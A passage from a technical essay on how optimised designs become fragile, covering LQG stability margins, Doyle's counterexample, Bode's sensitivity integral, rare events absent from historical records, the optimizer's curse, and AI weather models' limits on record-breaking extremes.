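Postlethwaite (2000), answering an engineer's question by email, explained that the margins of a controller that acts at intervals approach those of a continuous controller as sampling gets faster. At a fixed sampling rate, no minimum margin is guaranteed. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) describes a discrete-time LQR that tolerates a gain increase of less than 2√σ, where σ is the weight on control effort. At σ = 0.0001, that is less than 2%.

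A controller designed by optimisation can still have a large stability margin. In the MIT notes' example of a magnet holding an object in mid-air, an LQR controller scaled up by a factor of three had a phase margin of just over 80 degrees. A simple controller that reacts to position and speed had less than 30 degrees for a similar peak effort.

### Doyle's counterexample

LQG has no guaranteed margin at all. John Doyle, who later worked on the forest model with Carlson, showed this in 1978 with a plant that has two states, one action and one sensor:

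ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

ẋ₂ = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

A dot means a rate of change, w is a random disturbance of intensity σ, and v is sensor noise of intensity 1. Without control, both states grow exponentially. The optimal controller minimises the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u².

The LQR solution is u = −f(x₁ + x₂), with f = 2 + √(4 + q). Only y is measured, so LQG applies the same gain f to estimates of x₁ and x₂ from a Kalman filter. The filter runs a copy of the model alongside the plant and corrects both estimates by d times the difference between the measured and predicted y, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

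Suppose the real plant responds m times as strongly to u as the model does. The loop is stable only if every coefficient of its characteristic polynomial is positive. Two of the coefficients depend on m, which gives the conditions

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

So m must be less than 1 + 1/(df) and more than 1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df). Both d and f are greater than 4, so m must lie between 0.875 and 1.0625 whatever the values of q and σ. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and with q = σ = 1 the full stability test gives a range of 0.92 to 1.06. With q = σ = 10,000, the loop becomes unstable if the plant responds 0.01% too strongly. Yet if both states of the same plant are measured, LQR with q = 1 is stable for every m above 0.47.

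The estimator removes the guarantee because it predicts the effect of each action from the model. If e is the estimation error, k the vector of filter gains and C the row that picks out the measured state, then, leaving out the noise,

ė = (A − kC)e + (m − 1)Bu

When m = 1, the last term vanishes and the estimation error decays whatever the controller does. Otherwise, every action creates a new estimation error, which leads to another wrong action. The filter gain and the control gain multiply each other around this loop, so their product, df, appears in both conditions.

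Doyle's cost function makes matters worse because it penalises the movement of x₁ but not its position. The penalised quantity, x₁ + x₂, is the speed at which x₁ changes, apart from the disturbance. With a large q, the best controller stops fast movement and lets x₁ drift back to zero at a rate of only about 1/f. A very small change can then make x₁ drift slowly away from zero instead.

Recht, in *At least it's an ethos?* (2026), calls LQR's gain margins "a bit of a mathematical illusion", since they disappear once the controller has to allow for uncertain measurements. This slightly overstates the problem, because other controllers can have good margins with the same single sensor. A PID controller, the standard type in industry, reacts to the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Tuned with an ordinary rule, it keeps Doyle's plant stable for any gain above 0.33. The tradeoff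 is that it amplifies the fastest sensor noise 1,000 times and becomes unstable with a delay of 0.08 seconds, while LQG with q = σ = 1 tolerates 0.13 seconds.

### Getting the margin back

In *Robustness with observers*, Doyle and Stein (1979) described how to adjust the estimator so that the feedback loop approaches the LQR loop, a method called loop transfer recovery. The designer usually computes the estimator for a deliberately incorrect disturbance, which is very strong and enters at the same point as the control action. The resulting estimator gives little weight to the model's prediction of the control action's effect and follows the sensor instead.

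The table shows the effect on Doyle's plant with q = 1. The lag and delay columns show how much extra lag or delay makes each loop unstable.

| Design | Tolerated gain | Lag | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQG, Doyle's disturbance, σ = 1 | 0.92 to 1.06 | 9° | 0.13 s |
| LQG, disturbance at the input, σ = 1 | 0.91 to 1.08 | 9° | 0.13 s |
| LQG, disturbance at the input, σ = 10⁶ | 0.52 to 6.05 | 51° | 0.25 s |
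| LQG, disturbance at the input, σ = 10¹² | 0.47 to 167 | 61° | 0.27 s |
| LQR, both states measured | 0.47 to ∞ | 62° | 0.27 s |
| PID | 0.33 to ∞ | 46° | 0.08 s |

The effect of an assumed disturbance on the stability margin depends on where it enters the system. In Doyle's example the disturbance acts on both states at once, and assuming a stronger one only brings the upper gain limit closer to 1.

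Recovering stability margin on this plant greatly raises the LQG cost. If the real noise is what Doyle specified, with σ = 1, the optimal controller has an average cost of 401. A filter computed for an input disturbance of 2,700 widens the range of tolerated gain to between 0.64 and 2, but raises the cost to about 5,100. With an assumed disturbance of 10⁶, the cost is about 240,000, because the controller responds to even small fluctuations in sensor noise.

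Such bad cases may be rare in practice. MPC is closely related to LQG because it usually relies on an estimator too. It runs in many industrial plants, and engineers rarely report vanishing margins. *You are not fair with LQG!*, a note on one textbook's website, concedes that the book had shown LQG in a bad light. Carl-Fredrik Lindberg of Uppsala University had redesigned the controller in the book's example, with an estimator slightly faster than the regulator, and obtained a good response. But engineers may report little trouble partly because they adjust the weights until a sluggish or twitchy loop responds well. Most proofs that MPC is stable also assume perfect measurement of every state, so they don't rule out small margins when MPC relies on an estimator.

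Loop transfer recovery requires as many outputs as inputs and a minimum-phase plant, according to lecture slides from the University of Pisa (2021). The second requirement rules out a plant that first moves the wrong way, like an aircraft that dips briefly when the pilot pulls up. Ursu and Toader show that a controller designed with this method can also lose its robustness.

### Designing for the worst frequency

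LQG minimises an average over all frequencies, so a tall, narrow peak in the loop's response may add little to its cost. H-infinity control minimises the highest peak instead. Suppose that at each frequency the model's response may be wrong by any fraction up to r, a simple uncertainty set. The MIT notes show that the loop stays stable for every such error if

|L/(1 + L)| < 1/r at every frequency

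A peak of 2 therefore means that the loop tolerates errors below 50%. Doyle's LQG loop with q = σ = 1 fails when the gain is 5.6% too high, so its peak must be at least 18. Lowering the peak increases the margin but usually raises the average cost.

But the designer still has to choose which peak to lower. In 1997 L. H. Keel and S. P. Bhattacharyya argued that controllers designed by H-infinity and related methods could be so fragile that tiny changes in their own coefficients made the loop unstable. In one of their examples, the controller was designed to maximise the upper gain limit for the plant (s − 1)/(s² − s − 2). That limit reached 3.5, but the lower limit was 0.9992 and the phase margin was 0.17 degrees. A plant gain 0.1% lower than expected would have made the loop unstable.

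The argument drew sharp criticism, and *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Makila, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998) sets out both sides. Makila held that the problem was well known, that the examples were poor, and that a better criterion or a different implementation would fix the problem. Keel and Bhattacharyya disagreed on every point.

In *Fragility problem revisited*, Moreira and Basilio later recalculated the examples. They found a numerical error in the controller with the upper limit of 3.5, but the corrected version still had a lower limit of 0.9965. When they minimised the peak of |1/(1 + L)| instead, the loop had a phase margin of 19 degrees and tolerated gains from 0.75 to 1.50 and changes of 14% in the controller's coefficients.

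They also found that the measure of fragility was misleading. Keel and Bhattacharyya had concluded that a controller for a magnetic suspension could withstand coefficient changes of only about 10⁻¹³ percent, because they divided the size of the smallest harmful change by the size of the whole list of coefficients, which run from about 1,500 to 8 × 10¹⁷. That harmful change was an 80% cut in the smallest coefficient. If every coefficient can be off by the same percentage, the controller tolerates errors of 6.6%.

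The critics seem to be right about the numbers and right that a better criterion would have avoided the worst example. But that example is still a fair warning to anyone who optimises for robustness, because its designers raised one margin while the margins they had left out of the objective almost disappeared.

### Why some amplification is unavoidable

Even a well-chosen criterion cannot produce good performance at every frequency. The sensitivity S = 1/(1 + L) is the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance. When |S| = 0.1, feedback removes nine tenths of the effect, and when |S| = 2, feedback doubles the effect. A high peak in |S| also means a small stability margin, because 1/|S| is the distance from L to −1.

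In 1945 Hendrik Bode published a law that limits S. In its modern form, it applies to any stable loop in which L falls at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies:

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π × (sum of the plant's unstable growth rates)

For a plant that is stable by itself, the right-hand side is zero, so a controller that reduces disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others.

Suppose a controller cuts disturbances tenfold at all frequencies up to 10 radians per second. This contributes −10 × ln 10, or −23, to the integral. If the motors can respond up to 50 radians per second, the controller can spread the amplification between 10 and 50, where it must average a factor of 1.8. If the motors only reach 20 radians per second, the average factor is 10. If the plant is also unstable, with a deviation that grows at a rate of 5 per second, that adds 5π to the integral, and the average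 factor rises to 2.6 even with the faster motors. The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, was so unstable that its control system needed an exemption from the usual margin requirements.

LQR is exempt from this law because its L falls only as 1/ω. Kalman's inequality means that its |S| never exceeds 1. Real motors and sensors add lags that make L fall faster, so a real loop amplifies disturbances at some frequencies. On Doyle's plant with q = 10⁶, the LQR controller has a phase margin of nearly 90 degrees, but a delay of 0.0016 seconds makes the loop unstable.

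The integral also explains one way in which tuning a controller for expected conditions can worsen its performance in unexpected ones. If the disturbances in the design data are mostly slow, the optimiser reduces S at low frequencies and leaves the amplification at frequencies where the data contain little disturbance. The controller then makes a new vibration at those frequencies worse.

Some plants make a good compromise almost impossible. *The driver and the engineer* (Bernat, Chen and colleagues) cites a limit for plants that have both an unstable growth rate p and an unstable zero q, which describes a tendency to move the wrong way first. For every possible controller, the peak of |L/(1 + L)| is at least proportional to 1/|p − q|. This bound is large when p and q are nearly equal, and the remedy is then to move or add a sensor or motor.

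### Reinforcement learning on the same plant

Unlike LQG, a policy trained by trial and error does not need an explicit model. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether this helps on Doyle's plant, sampled every 0.1 seconds, with q = σ = 1,000. In this setup, the optimal LQG controller tolerates gains from 0.9802 to 1.0007.

Venkataraman and Seiler trained a policy with four adjustable numbers. From each of 30,000 random starting points, an algorithm took 100 steps in the direction that raised the expected reward. The best resulting policy had a cost 8.3% above the optimum and stayed stable only for gains from 0.963 to 1.011, so a plant that responded 1.1% too strongly would make it unstable. A shortage of data cannot explain this result, because they computed the rewards exactly instead of estimating them from simulated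 runs. They warn that a policy trained on one robot could fail on another of the same model because factories do not make identical robots.

Their proposed remedy is easy to add to training. In each run, they multiplied the policy's action by a random factor between 1 − b and 1 + b before it reached the plant, and they averaged the reward over these factors. They tried b from 0.1 to 0.4 and repeated the training 20 times at each level. Increasing b widened the margin but worsened performance, so b can be used to set the trade-off between the two.

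Adding noise alone does not teach a controller to tolerate gain errors. On this plant, the margins shrink as the random disturbance gets stronger. The disturbance has the same strength whatever the controller does, while the effect of a gain error grows with the control action. A policy trained only with noise is therefore never penalised for acting too forcefully on a plant that responds slightly more strongly than expected.

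Venkataraman and Seiler repeated the exercise on a simplified flexible aircraft. The optimal LQG controller became unstable with an error of about 1%. Their policies had too few adjustable numbers to represent that controller, but some of the 25 trained without perturbations were almost as fragile. The least robust tolerated an error of about 1.3% and the most robust 31%, though the two performed similarly. Ordinary training may therefore produce either a robust policy or a fragile one. Training with random perturbations again widened the margin but made performance somewhat worse.

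### How much data a fragile plant needs

A designer could instead try to measure the plant so accurately that a small margin is enough. Lee and colleagues worked out how much data this takes. An experimenter records N runs of an unknown plant, and any algorithm at all turns the recordings into a fixed linear controller. The excess cost is the average amount by which that controller costs more than the best one. If the plant has one unknown number θ, then for large enough N the worst excess cost among plants close to the real one is at least

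H/(4 × I × N)

H measures how sharply the cost rises when the designer uses a slightly wrong θ. I is the Fisher information, which measures how much one run reveals about θ. A fragile plant has a large H, so the designer needs a lot of data unless each run reveals correspondingly more about θ.

Given enough data, nominal control, which treats the fitted model as exact, comes within a factor of two of this bound, so no other method could do much better with the same data.

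Lee and colleagues' first example is a discrete-time plant similar to Doyle's, in which the strength of the control input is unknown. Here σ is both the weight on control effort and the variance of the sensor noise. As σ falls, H grows as 2,048/σ^1.5 while the information per run levels off. Cutting σ from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore multiplies the data needed for a given excess cost by 1,000. The best achievable cost barely changes, so the designer could not detect the problem from it. A better sensor makes the controller harder to learn because the optimal design becomes more aggressive. If the controller can measure both states, H grows only as 1/√σ. They call the example contrived, but they also give a stable plant whose H grows at the same rate, though H is about 800 times smaller.

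Fragility does not always require so much more data. In another example, an unstable zero lies at a distance ξ from the plant's poles. As ξ shrinks, H grows at least as fast as 1/ξ⁷, but the information from each run also grows, at most as fast as 1/ξ³. Halving ξ multiplies the bound on excess cost by about 16. The best achievable cost also rises, by a factor of up to eight, so the bound only doubles relative to that cost.

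A plant is most worrying when it is both sensitive and hard to identify. In a third example, the sensor reads x₁ + s·x₂. As s grows, H rises in proportion to s and the information per run falls as 1/s². The data requirement therefore grows as s³, so doubling s multiplies it by eight. Using strong random inputs during the experiment gave almost 1,000 times as much information per run, though the information still fell as s grew.

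With too little data, a designer may not notice the problem. Bernat and colleagues repeatedly fitted models to a plant that is almost impossible to control, designed the optimal controller for each model, and compared its predicted cost with its real cost. Early on, when there was little data, many of the controllers were unstable on the real plant. Most of these had predicted costs below the true optimum, so a designer who chose the controller with the lowest predicted cost would have chosen one of the worst.

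All of this assumes that the fitted model can match the real plant. Lee and colleagues show that if the designer fixes one input coefficient at a value that is wrong by ε, the excess cost is roughly proportional to ε²H. Recording more runs does not reduce this excess cost.

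## What a historical record leaves out

Records of past conditions can mislead a designer even when every measurement is correct. A ten-year record misses many rare events. When a designer uses it to compare options, the option that looks best usually looks better than it is. Conditions may also have changed since the record began.

### Events that never made it into the record

Suppose a disastrous cold snap has a chance p of one in 5,000 on any given day, independently of other days. The chance that n days pass without one is

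(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−np)

If a bad day, such as a cold snap, occurs once in 5,000 days on average, a ten-year record of about 3,652 days has an expected 0.73 bad days and a 48% chance of containing none. An optimiser that works only from a record with none gives the cold snap no weight. If bad days come in spells of five, the same average means one spell in 25,000 days, and the chance that a ten-year record contains none rises to 86%.

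Leaving out one event this rare would often do little harm, but there may be many such events. If 100 different conditions each occur on one day in 5,000, a ten-year record misses about 48 of them, and one of those 48 occurs every 104 days on average. A designer can estimate this rate without knowing what the missing conditions are. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out that the rate is roughly the number of conditions recorded exactly once, divided by the number of days in the record. In this example, about 35 conditions would be recorded once in 3,652 days, which gives a rate of one in 104.

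A record without failures does limit how common failures can be. The designer asks how large p would have to be before n clean days became a surprise. With the usual threshold of 5%,

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The textbook confidence interval doesn't work here because its width depends on the observed failure rate. With no observed failures, the width is zero, which would imply that failure is impossible. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) describes the rule as very accurate for large n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urges surgeons to remember it whenever they read of an operation with a complication rate of zero.

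Ten years without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure every 3.3 years (1,217 days). Showing with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one day in 5,000 would take 15,000 failure-free days (41 years). Confirming that the Texas grid operator meets its target of one breach in ten years would take 30 years without a breach.

### A reserve that depends on four days

Suppose a grid operator buys r megawatts of reserve every day at $10 per megawatt. If demand exceeds the forecast by more than r, each missing megawatt costs $10,000. With X for the forecast error, the expected daily cost is

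10r + 10,000 × E[max(X − r, 0)]

One more megawatt of reserve costs $10 every day and saves $10,000 on days when X is greater than the reserve, r. It is worth buying as long as the chance of such a day is above 10/10,000, or 0.1%, so the best reserve is the 99.9th percentile of X.

In ten years, only about four days lie above that percentile, and the other 3,648 hardly affect the estimate. If the operator sets the reserve at the fourth-largest error on record, then in nine records out of ten the true chance of a shortage will be between one day in 2,700 and one in 470.

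The operator can use those days by assuming a shape for the whole distribution, but the answer then depends on the shape. Suppose the errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 100 MW. For a normal distribution, the ordinary bell curve, the 99.9th percentile is 309 MW. For a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has much heavier tails, it is 590 MW.

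If the errors follow the Student t distribution but the operator plans for a normal distribution, shortages occur on one day in 157 instead of one in 1,000, about six times as often. The operator expects to pay $3,370 a day on average but pays $13,600. The larger reserve would have cost $8,900.

This mistake is easy to catch, because ten years of these daily errors would include about 51 that are more than three standard deviations from zero, compared with ten under a normal distribution. It is much harder to tell how quickly the tail falls off beyond the few most extreme observations.

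### Extrapolating the tail

The usual repair is extreme value theory, which models only the largest observations. The designer picks a high threshold u and looks at how far the data exceed it. For a wide range of distributions, whatever the rest of the data look like, these excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > u + y, given that X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/a)^(−1/ξ)

The scale a sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ sets how heavy the tail is. A normal distribution has ξ = 0 (where the formula becomes exp(−y/a)), and the Student t above has ξ = 1/3. If ξ is negative, the tail ends at a finite maximum.

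In the reserve example, the operator could fit the curve to the highest 5% of errors, which gives 183 days to work with instead of four. The threshold is then 136 MW and the average excess 88 MW. The 99.9th percentile is

r = u + (a/ξ)(50^ξ − 1)

where 50 is the ratio of 5% to 0.1%. If the fit gives ξ = 0.33, the reserve comes to 607 MW, close to the correct 590. The standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so any value from 0.14 to 0.53 is plausible. With the average excess held at 88 MW, that range moves the reserve only between 530 and 680 MW.

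The same fit is nearly useless far beyond the data. For an error so large that it occurs on one day in 100,000, the estimates run from 1,400 to 7,200 MW, and the true value is 2,770 MW. Lowering the threshold would add data and narrow the range, but it would also make the fit less trustworthy, because the Pareto formula holds only in the tail.

Extreme value theory also assumes that unseen extremes come from the same source as the largest recorded ones. If the worst 183 days in the record came from ordinary forecasting mistakes, the fitted curve describes only those mistakes and contains no information about a pipeline freezing for the first time. The fit also needs separate events, so five days of one cold spell should count as one. Where the tail remains uncertain, a designer can instead optimise against a range of distributions.

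### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose a designer tests ten controllers and keeps the one with the best measured performance. Each measurement is unbiased, meaning its error averages zero, but a controller is more likely to come first if its error happened to be favourable. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

If all ten controllers are equally good and the errors are independent and normal, the winner looks better than it is by 1.54 standard errors on average. With three controllers the figure is 0.85, and with 100 it is 2.51. The overestimate is even larger for an optimiser that searches millions of settings, although it grows more slowly than it would with independent errors because similar settings share much of their error. The overestimate shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart, and this result still held after Smith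 and Winkler corrected their simulation figures in 2007.

If the options are equally good, choosing the one that did best in trials does no harm, though it will probably do worse in use than it did in the trials. It leads to bad choices when some options are harder to measure than others. Suppose ten cautious controllers each cost $1,000 a day, and ten aggressive ones each cost $1,020 because they occasionally fail. Trials measure the cautious ones with a standard error of $5 and the aggressive ones with a standard error of $40, because whether a failure happens during a trial is largely luck. On average, the best-looking cautious controller appears to cost $992 and the best-looking aggressive one $958. If the errors are normally distributed, the designer picks an aggressive controller more than nine times in ten.

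Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards what the designer would have expected before the test:

adjusted estimate = m + τ²/(τ² + s²) × (estimate − m)

Here m is the typical cost of such controllers, τ is how much their true costs vary and s is the standard error of the test. With m = $1,010 and τ = $20, the aggressive controller's estimated cost rises from $958 to $1,000 and the cautious one's from $992 to $993, so the cautious controller now has the lower estimate. The adjustment works only if s is right. If no aggressive controller failed during the trials, their measured costs will look steady, so the designer will underestimate s and the adjustment will be too weak.

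The designer can also test the winner again on fresh data. This gives an unbiased estimate of its performance, but retesting does not help if the designer has already rejected a better controller.

### Optimised portfolios against equal weights

Investment offers a good test of optimising from records, because there is an obvious rival that needs no data. An investor with N assets can simply put 1/N of the money in each. The optimised alternative, mean-variance optimisation, chooses the weights

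w = (1/γ)Σ⁻¹μ

where μ holds the expected returns above a safe interest rate, Σ their variances and covariances, and γ the investor's aversion to risk. The investor has to estimate μ and Σ from past returns.

*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 optimising methods with equal weights on seven data sets, using returns that were not used to fit the methods. None of the 14, many of which correct for estimation error, consistently beat equal weights on the Sharpe ratio (average return above the safe rate, divided by its standard deviation), on a measure that penalises risk directly, or on the amount of trading. The paper also calculated how much history the optimisers would need to beat equal weights, based on typical figures for US shares. They would need about 3,000 months, or 250 years, with 25 assets, and twice that with 50.

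The reason is similar to the one for the antenna, whose large weights cancelled only on paper. Suppose two funds have the same expected return, each has a standard deviation of 20% a year, and their returns have a correlation of 0.95. Over ten years, the difference between their average annual returns has a standard error of two percentage points. If one fund is two points a year ahead by luck, then according to the formula an investor with γ = 3 should buy extra shares in it worth 167% of their wealth and bet the same amount against the other. The position looks almost safe because the funds' risks nearly cancel.

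Practitioners objected to equal weighting. An article in the trade magazine Benefits Canada argued that it ignores essential investment knowledge, and that better inputs, such as estimates that change with market conditions, can make optimisation work. Errors in expected returns do more damage than errors in covariances, so many researchers turned to portfolios that minimise variance and ignore expected returns. *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* notes that the success of methods for reducing estimation risk depends on sample size.

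The replies are open to the same selection effect. Researchers who propose a rule that beats equal weights have often tested it on only a few data sets, and Li warns in *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N* that the choice of data sets may explain the result. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the original comparison and concluded that equal weights are still hard to beat (*The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*). This work shows that an optimiser's advantage on past data can be smaller than its estimation error. It doesn't show that equal weights are a good rule for a power grid, where assets differ far more than shares do and engineers know a lot about each one.

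### When the past goes out of date

A longer record would reduce both problems if conditions stayed the same. Engineers who build dams and flood defences have traditionally assumed that they will. In *Stationarity is dead*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) define stationarity as the idea that natural systems fluctuate within an unchanging range, and argue that climate change has made this assumption untenable. At the time, the world was spending over half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure, much of it designed to last for decades.

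A modest shift in the average makes extremes much more common, as with the homes that switched to electric heating. If a river's annual flood peaks follow a normal distribution and their average rises by half a standard deviation, the flood that used to come once in 100 years comes about once in 30.

Milly and colleagues want planners to use models whose probabilities change over time, though they admit the uncertainties are large. Some hydrologists object that such models can do worse than models with fixed probabilities, because a trend is one more thing to estimate from the same short record. Rivers also have wet and dry periods that last for decades, so an apparent trend may be part of a slow natural swing.

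A simple calculation can check the first objection. Suppose annual flood peaks have a standard deviation of 30% of their average, years are independent and the record covers 50 years. A planner wants to estimate the average level 50 years after the record ends. If the planner assumes no trend, the estimate has a standard error of 4%. Fitting a straight line raises that to 22%. Ignoring the trend is more accurate unless the true level changes by more than about 22% between the middle of the record and the target date. A planner who has physical reasons to expect a large change should not ignore it, but the record will often be too short to estimate its size from the data alone.

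Discarding old data has a cost too. Suppose a grid's winter peak rises by 0.3 GW a year, and single winters scatter around that trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 GW. The average of the last n winters lags behind the current level by about 0.15n, so its mean squared error is

1.5²/n + (0.15n)²

A record of about four winters (n = 3.7) may be the best basis for estimating the current average, but it contains almost no information about a one-in-100 winter, so no single record length suits both purposes.

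### Weather models and storms they never saw

Experiments with AI weather models show what happens when researchers deliberately remove extremes from the historical record. These models are neural networks that learn from decades of past weather to predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead, while conventional models calculate it from the equations of physics. The AI models don't choose actions, but people use forecasts to decide when to order evacuations and buy reserve power.

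Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained the AI model FourCastNet on several versions of the weather data from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, roughly the level of a Category 3 cyclone, which took out 25% of the data. For a control version, they removed the same amount at random but kept all the strong cyclones. They trained five copies of the model on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

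The control copies did about as well as copies trained on all the data. In forecasts from the copies trained without strong cyclones, each storm strengthened until its pressure approached 988 hectopascals, then almost stopped strengthening and barely got below 980. If a forecast began when the storm was already stronger than anything tropical in the training data, these copies predicted that it would weaken. Nothing in their output warned of the error. They scored about as well as the others on global weather, weak cyclones and even the paths of strong ones, so the standard tests would not have exposed the problem.

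The model could still learn from events elsewhere if the same physical process drove them. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the model still predicted that storms there would intensify, often to well below 970 hectopascals. Deep storms outside the tropics, which remained in every version of the training data, did not help it predict this. Their pressure is equally low, but they draw their energy from temperature contrasts instead of from condensing water vapour.

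One remedy is to train on storms that have not happened. Meteorologists use the term gray swan for an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and searched for small changes to the initial weather that would turn it towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy turned in 2012. They found changes that did so, and the resulting storm had a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Such a search shows that a storm is possible in the weather model, but estimating how likely it is takes special sampling methods.

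### Records in the real world

Sun and colleagues created their gap artificially, whereas Zhang, Fischer and colleagues looked for real ones. For *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026, first posted in 2025), they collected cases from 2018 and 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a place went beyond anything seen there in that calendar month from 1979 to 2017. There were about 163,000 heat records in 2020 alone, counting each grid cell and time separately. They compared three leading AI models on these cases with HRES, the European weather centre's main physics-based forecast.

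Most of the AI models beat HRES over all days in 2020, but HRES beat all of them on record-breaking events at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. The underestimate grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the previous record was broken, as if the predictions had a soft cap.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) dispute the comparison in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. The AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested were trained to minimise squared error, so they predict the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES predicts one possible outcome. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42 degrees and the record is 41, a perfect forecast of the average is 39, which misses the record every time the high reaches 42.

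Such a forecast would even underestimate the temperature by more on hotter days. Suppose it explains 90% of the variation in temperature, and everything is normally distributed. Days that turn out 10 degrees warmer than usual will then have been forecast, on average, to be 9 degrees warmer, and days that turn out 20 degrees warmer to be 18 degrees warmer. Picking out the record days afterwards selects for days when the temperature exceeded the forecast, much as picking the controller that looks best selects for errors in its favour.

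Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. In 2022, 39 to 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the European centre's physics-based ensemble. For Google's WeatherNext 2, an AI ensemble, the figure was 9 to 17%. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 also scored 24% better at predicting whether a record would be broken. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to 9 to 16%, but its overall scores on records were still worse than WeatherNext 2's.

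These results depend on which data the forecasts are checked against. The figures above use the European centre's own starting analysis, on which the AI models had trained. Against ERA5, an older reconstruction of past weather, the rankings were mixed. Against thermometers at 5,778 weather stations, the AI models again did better, but by a smaller margin. Even so, 50 to 52% of station records exceeded every member of their ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. The study covers only temperature, and only one year.

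Averaging seems to explain part of the original result, as Wessel and colleagues argue, but it may not explain all of it. Zhang and colleagues also varied the warning threshold, so that a muted forecast could still earn credit for ranking days correctly, and the physics-based model HRES still did better than the AI model GraphCast. They expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble with records, but for heat in 2022 the ensembles did better than physics-based forecasts.

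Predicting a local record is also a weaker test than the one Sun and colleagues set. A temperature that would break the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and a model trained on global data has examples from Madrid. Similarly, GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain of 2024 well, and Zhang and colleagues mention this as a sign that models can apply what they learned from similar events in other regions. Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical cyclones in every region from the training data, so their model had no similar events to learn from.

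### The hurricane forecasts of 2026

AI has become very good at forecasting hurricanes. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026), Alet, Andersson and colleagues describe a Google DeepMind model whose five-day forecasts of a cyclone's position were off by an average of 230 km in 2023 and 2024, compared with 370 km for the European centre's ensemble. Its three-day forecasts of wind speed were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised US hurricane model. In September, Lowry (2026) reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that DeepMind's track forecasts had so far that year beaten even the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that when Hurricane Isaias formed in October, conventional models first forecast a track towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's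 model correctly forecast one towards the Florida Panhandle from the start.

As Alet and colleagues write, their results challenge the view that machine learning does poorly on extremes, but those results mostly don't test extrapolation. Large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and those winds are not rare, so even copies of FourCastNet trained without any strong cyclones could predict the paths of strong ones. For wind speed, the DeepMind team filled the gap in the data by training their model on nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, including the strongest, as well as on global weather.

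The same weaknesses appear where the data are thin or coarse. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI ensemble forecast tracks better than a physics-based one for about 90% of the 41 storms scored from 2025, but underestimated peak winds. The AI ensemble had trained on gridded weather data that blur a cyclone's strongest winds. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that an earlier AI model, Pangu-Weather, predicted typhoon tracks better than conventional models overall from 2020 to 2024, but did worse on the few typhoons that turned suddenly.

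Forecasters can combine the two kinds of model. Alet and colleagues found that their AI model's errors were at most slightly more similar to conventional models' errors than those were to one another, and often less similar. Adding the AI model to the average that US forecasters already use improved track forecasts by 28% and wind-speed forecasts by 6%. For wind speed several days ahead, the average of conventional models was still more accurate than the AI model alone.

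## Optimising against a range of probability distributions

The grid operator who assumed a bell curve when forecast errors had heavy tails paid four times the expected cost. Designers can reduce their dependence on one estimated distribution in several ways. The simplest methods still use a single distribution, but limit the chance or the size of a bad outcome under it. With more cautious methods, designers look for a decision that does well under every distribution in a range.

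### Allowing failure with a stated probability

A chance constraint lets a decision x fail with a probability of at most ε:

minimise c(x) subject to P(g(x, w) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε

To check this directly, the designer needs the full distribution of the disturbance w, and even then the probability is often too hard to compute. *Uncertain Convex Programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) uses a random sample instead. The designer draws N values of w, called scenarios, and finds the x with the lowest objective value that satisfies the constraint in all of them.

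Suppose x is a single reserve, set to the largest forecast error in N days. If the next day's error comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 errors, so the chance that it exceeds the reserve is 1/(N + 1). When a convex problem has n numbers to choose, at most n scenarios determine the best plan, as two binding constraints did in the warehouse example. The chance of a violation is then at most n/(N + 1) on average.

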